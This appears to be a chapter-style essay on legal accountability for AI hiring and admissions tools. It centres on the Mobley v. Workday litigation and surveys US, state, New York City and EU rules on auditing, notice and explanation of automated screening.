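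A closely watched US lawsuit tests who has to answer for a screening model. The defendant is Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one turned him down. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the order that let the case go ahead, describes one application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected less than an hour later. Probably nobody read it. But the speed doesn't show whose rule rejected him, because a simple filter written by the employer would be just as fast as a vendor's model.

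US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not shown any sign that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She allowed the disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability to proceed.

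Mobley also had to explain why these laws, which cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, apply to a software company. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was its customers' agent, and in July 2024 Lin accepted this as plausible. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to somebody else, and Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools do part of the hiring by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

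She also said that the company that made a spreadsheet is not responsible if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones. A vendor is therefore liable for what its own model adds to the decision, but not for carrying out a rule that the employer chose.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which other people with similar claims can choose to join. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), defines the group as applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Mobley needed only "substantial allegations" at this stage, so the order is not evidence that the tools are biased. Its immediate effect was to let him notify other applicants.

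It left open what counts as a recommendation. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. Which of these ratings count as a recommendation could determine whether there is any disparity to complain about, as these invented figures show.

| | Strong | Good | Fair | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
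| 100 applicants under 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 applicants aged 40 or over | 20 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, the older group's rate is 20% against 30%, a ratio of 0.67. If "good" also counts, the rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92. The right cutoff depends on which applicants recruiters went on to consider, and only the employers know that.

### The applicants win on law and struggle for evidence

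Lin's main legal rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the applicants. In March she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so this ruling could be overturned on appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

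In June she allowed claims under California law, including those of applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, so the applicants don't first have to prove that each employer broke the law. Workday told HR Dive that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process.

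The applicants have had much less success getting data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the employers had told the applicants to ask Workday for the data. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

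Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday possesses its customers' data, which sit on its servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the answer in July was no, because the data are in separate accounts that Workday's contracts stop it from freely opening. PYMNTS, relaying a law firm's article, states that Workday did have to produce historical data behind its bias audits, so the applicants may have somewhat more data than these rulings suggest.

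In a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court also accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the records it used to evaluate bias. A company can test for bias without such data, for example by guessing race from names or by changing the names on identical résumés. But outsiders can't judge how good Workday's tests are while they remain confidential.

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would cover everyone affected without each person having to join. The software handles a large share of US hiring. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through it in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers.

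Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, together with a request to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages.

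Configuration matters because a skills-match score depends both on the posting, which the employer writes, and on how the vendor's model reads the posting and the résumé. If an employer asks for five recently released programming tools, older applicants may score lower even if the model reads every résumé correctly. An expert could separate the two causes by giving the model pairs of résumés with the same skills but different graduation years. Any difference in scores within a pair would come from the model, not from the employer's requirements.

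Workday also points out, much less persuasively, that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. But employers made only about eight offers for every 100 applications in 2024, so most applications fail with or without AI. If a feature halved older applicants' chance of an offer, from 8% to 4%, their rejection rate would rise only from 92% to 96%, and nearly all of their accounts would be the same.

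The same figures cast some doubt on the claim that few of the 15,000 were scored. About 18% of the employers in those accounts had enabled a feature, so someone who applied to ten employers chosen at random from such a list would have an 87% chance of applying to at least one that had enabled it. This estimate is rough, since an employer may have enabled a feature after the person applied, or for other vacancies. The gap in the evidence may reflect missing records as much as an absence of scoring.

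Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few could afford the experts such a case needs.

### The federal retreat

The US government has stopped supporting the legal theory behind Mobley's case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, backed him in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency cited its own guidance on adverse impact in software, which it later deleted. A presidential order in 2025 led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop disparate-impact cases.

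On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, arguing that they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* identifies these as the employee selection guidelines in effect since 1978, which are the source of the four-fifths rule.

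The opinion doesn't change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law claims remain. The opinion also concerns Title VII, the law on race, sex and religion, whereas the 15,000 people opposing Workday are suing under a separate law on age. The opinion's more immediate effect may be on whether employers keep testing for unintentional bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how it complicates that decision. An employer that finds a racial gap and corrects it might now face a complaint that the correction was itself discriminatory.

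### State, city and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit every year of software that substantially assists hiring decisions. Employers must publish the ratio of each sex and racial group's selection rate to the highest group's, and must notify candidates ten business days before using the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley first sued.

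If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss a gap among higher scores. Suppose two groups have the same median, but 5% of one group and only 2% of the other score above 80. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.4.

Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its software doesn't "substantially" assist decisions and publish nothing. Employers with bad results have a reason to decide this. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*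 (2026), but someone has to find the violation first. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. Under separate rules from the state's privacy agency, businesses must start giving notice and explanations of automated hiring decisions in January 2027. The privacy rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so vendors and their customers have a strong incentive to keep a person nominally in charge.

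According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Colorado legislators created a broader duty to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, then postponed it. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that the duty would take effect at the end of June.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring and college admission software as high-risk. The vendor must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer or college must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its results and tell applicants that it is being used. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the start date for most of these duties from August 2026 to as late as December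 2027.

The Act also requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people the vendor intends the system to be used on. A model trained only on past hires will have trouble meeting that standard. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing the selective labels problem.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it. A vendor in Europe would therefore find it hard to argue that it only supplies a score and that its customers make all the decisions.

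Fewer of these rules apply to American colleges. New York City's law covers only jobs. Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, applies to nearly every college, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't use it to sue over disparate impact. A rejected student suing under Title VI would have to prove intentional discrimination, the claim that failed in Mobley's case. Most of what the public knows about admissions models has come from individuals and the press rather than from disclosures required by law. Two lecturers reported St George's, the developers of GRADE published a paper about it, and a student newspaper revealed the software at North Carolina.

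### What each duty can reveal

| Duty | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate audit | Adverse impact | Whether the rejected applicants were able, and whether the score predicts anything |
| Proof of job-relatedness | A target with little connection to the work | How rejected applicants would have done |
| Notice | That a model scored the applicant | How well the model works |
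| Explanation | Wrong facts in a file, or an irrelevant input | Patterns across groups, and the effect of the other applicants |
| Human review | Strengths in a file that the model missed | Mistakes in files that nobody opens |

An auditor can calculate selection rates for every job without waiting for outcome data. The rates are useful for deciding which jobs to investigate, but they are a poor basis for deciding who is at fault, for the reasons given in the previous section.

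We would learn more from proof of job-relatedness. Under Title VII, once applicants show a disparate impact, the employer has to show that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, applicants can win by identifying an equally good alternative with less impact. In age cases, the employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

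An employer can try to prove job-relatedness by showing that scores predict performance, but it has performance records only for the people it hired. The 1978 guidelines also accept content validity, which requires no performance records. The employer instead shows that a test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A skills-match score measures applicants against the requirements in the posting, so to defend it this way, the employer would have to show that the job needs those requirements. Years of experience, which many postings demand, hardly predict performance.

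A duty to give notice would have settled one of the main disputes in the Workday case, even though it looks like the weakest duty. If every employer had told applicants which tool scored them and kept a log, the 15,000 applicants would know whether they belonged in the collective action.

Explanations work best when the reasons are simple. At St George's, an explanation that included the line "15 points for a non-European name" would have quickly ended the program. Explanations work less well when places are limited, because an applicant who learns that she scored 77 and needed 80 can't tell whether 77 would have been enough the year before. And if a language model produces both a score and the reasons for it, those reasons may not describe what determined the score.

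A recruiter who reviews only the model's top 50 of 500 applicants will never find a mistake in the other 450, and a reviewer who sees the model's score first may agree with it for that reason. An employer could have someone read a random sample of the rejected files without seeing the scores. If it then hired a few of those applicants, it would also learn how some people below the cut-off perform. These hires would not represent everyone the model rejected, because the reviewer picked the most promising, but their performance could show that the model was missing good applicants.

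None of the five duties would reveal a feedback loop. To find one, an investigator needs several years of records that show which version of the model scored each applicant, whom it rejected, and which outcomes were used to train the next version. California's four-year rule could preserve some of these records.

### Is a model easier to investigate than a person?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is now, partly because developers have to state their target explicitly. Nobody can have a manager who turned down a woman decide again about the same person as a man, but an investigator with access to a model can run that test thousands of times. The investigator can also check who was in the training data and which inputs the model could use.

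The history of these tools partly supports this. Collier found an 18-point penalty at St George's with one file and a few minutes at a terminal, whereas economists had to send roughly 83,000 fictitious applications to measure a gap of about two percentage points among human employers.

However, Collier worked at the school. After more than three years of litigation, the applicants suing Workday have neither its bias tests nor its customers' applicant data, and the two sides still disagree about which applicants the software scored. Outsiders have gained large-scale access mainly when companies agreed to it, as pymetrics did when it gave researchers its records. Even full access to the model would not show how a recruiter used its scores.

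Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this. They claim that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires organisations to keep the relevant records and open them to investigators. The Workday case is consistent with that claim, but it shows that the condition is hard to meet. Companies currently have incentives not to meet it. Maatman and colleagues, for example, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay confidential.

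A legislature could change that fairly easily. One of the magistrate judge's reasons for protecting Workday's tests was that the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. If the law required vendors to submit specified tests, they could hardly claim that those tests existed only for legal advice. Vendors could object that they would then test less, but they could cut back only on tests that remained voluntary.

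### The case against deciding by prediction

Better records would not satisfy critics who think that organisations should not make these decisions by predicting individuals' futures at all. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make this argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and use the prediction to make a decision about that person.

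They identify seven flaws that such systems tend to share:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target differs from what the organisation really cares about.
- The training data don't match the people the system is used on.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that technical adjustments can't fully repair.
- A meaningful chance to appeal uses up much of the time that the system was supposed to save.
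- People change their behaviour in response.

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws, though each may be familiar, recur because of how the systems work, so developers can't treat them as faults to fix later. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

We can roughly check the point about appeals against GRADE, which saved the Texas department about 404 hours of faculty time in 2013. The department rejected 496 people. If all of them had appealed and each had received a half-hour review, the reviews would have taken 248 hours, or about 61% of the time saved. In practice, far fewer people would appeal.

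The best reply to Wang and colleagues is that a selective employer or college can't avoid predicting. It has to turn most applicants away, and the people who read the files are also guessing how applicants will do, usually from the same incomplete experience of past hires. Their guesses are often poor, as the low validity of unstructured interviews shows, so a model with all seven flaws could still choose better than the recruiters it replaces.

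But the reply works only if someone has made that comparison. It also doesn't justify using one model across hundreds of employers, where a single mistake can count against an applicant at one employer after another, in a way that one interviewer's mistake can't. Organisations also have choices besides a model and an unstructured interview, including structured interviews, work samples, published formulas and lotteries among qualified applicants.

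The argument also covers less of current practice than it seems to. GRADE predicted a committee's decisions, not students' performance, and Workday told the court that its software does not predict "applicants' likelihood of success in a role". A tool that only measures how well a résumé matches a posting may fall outside the definition, although it screens out applicants just as effectively. Its vendor does not have to defend a prediction, but the employer still has to explain why a close match is a good reason to interview someone.

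Wang and colleagues seem to me right about who should have to produce the evidence, because applicants can't get it for themselves.
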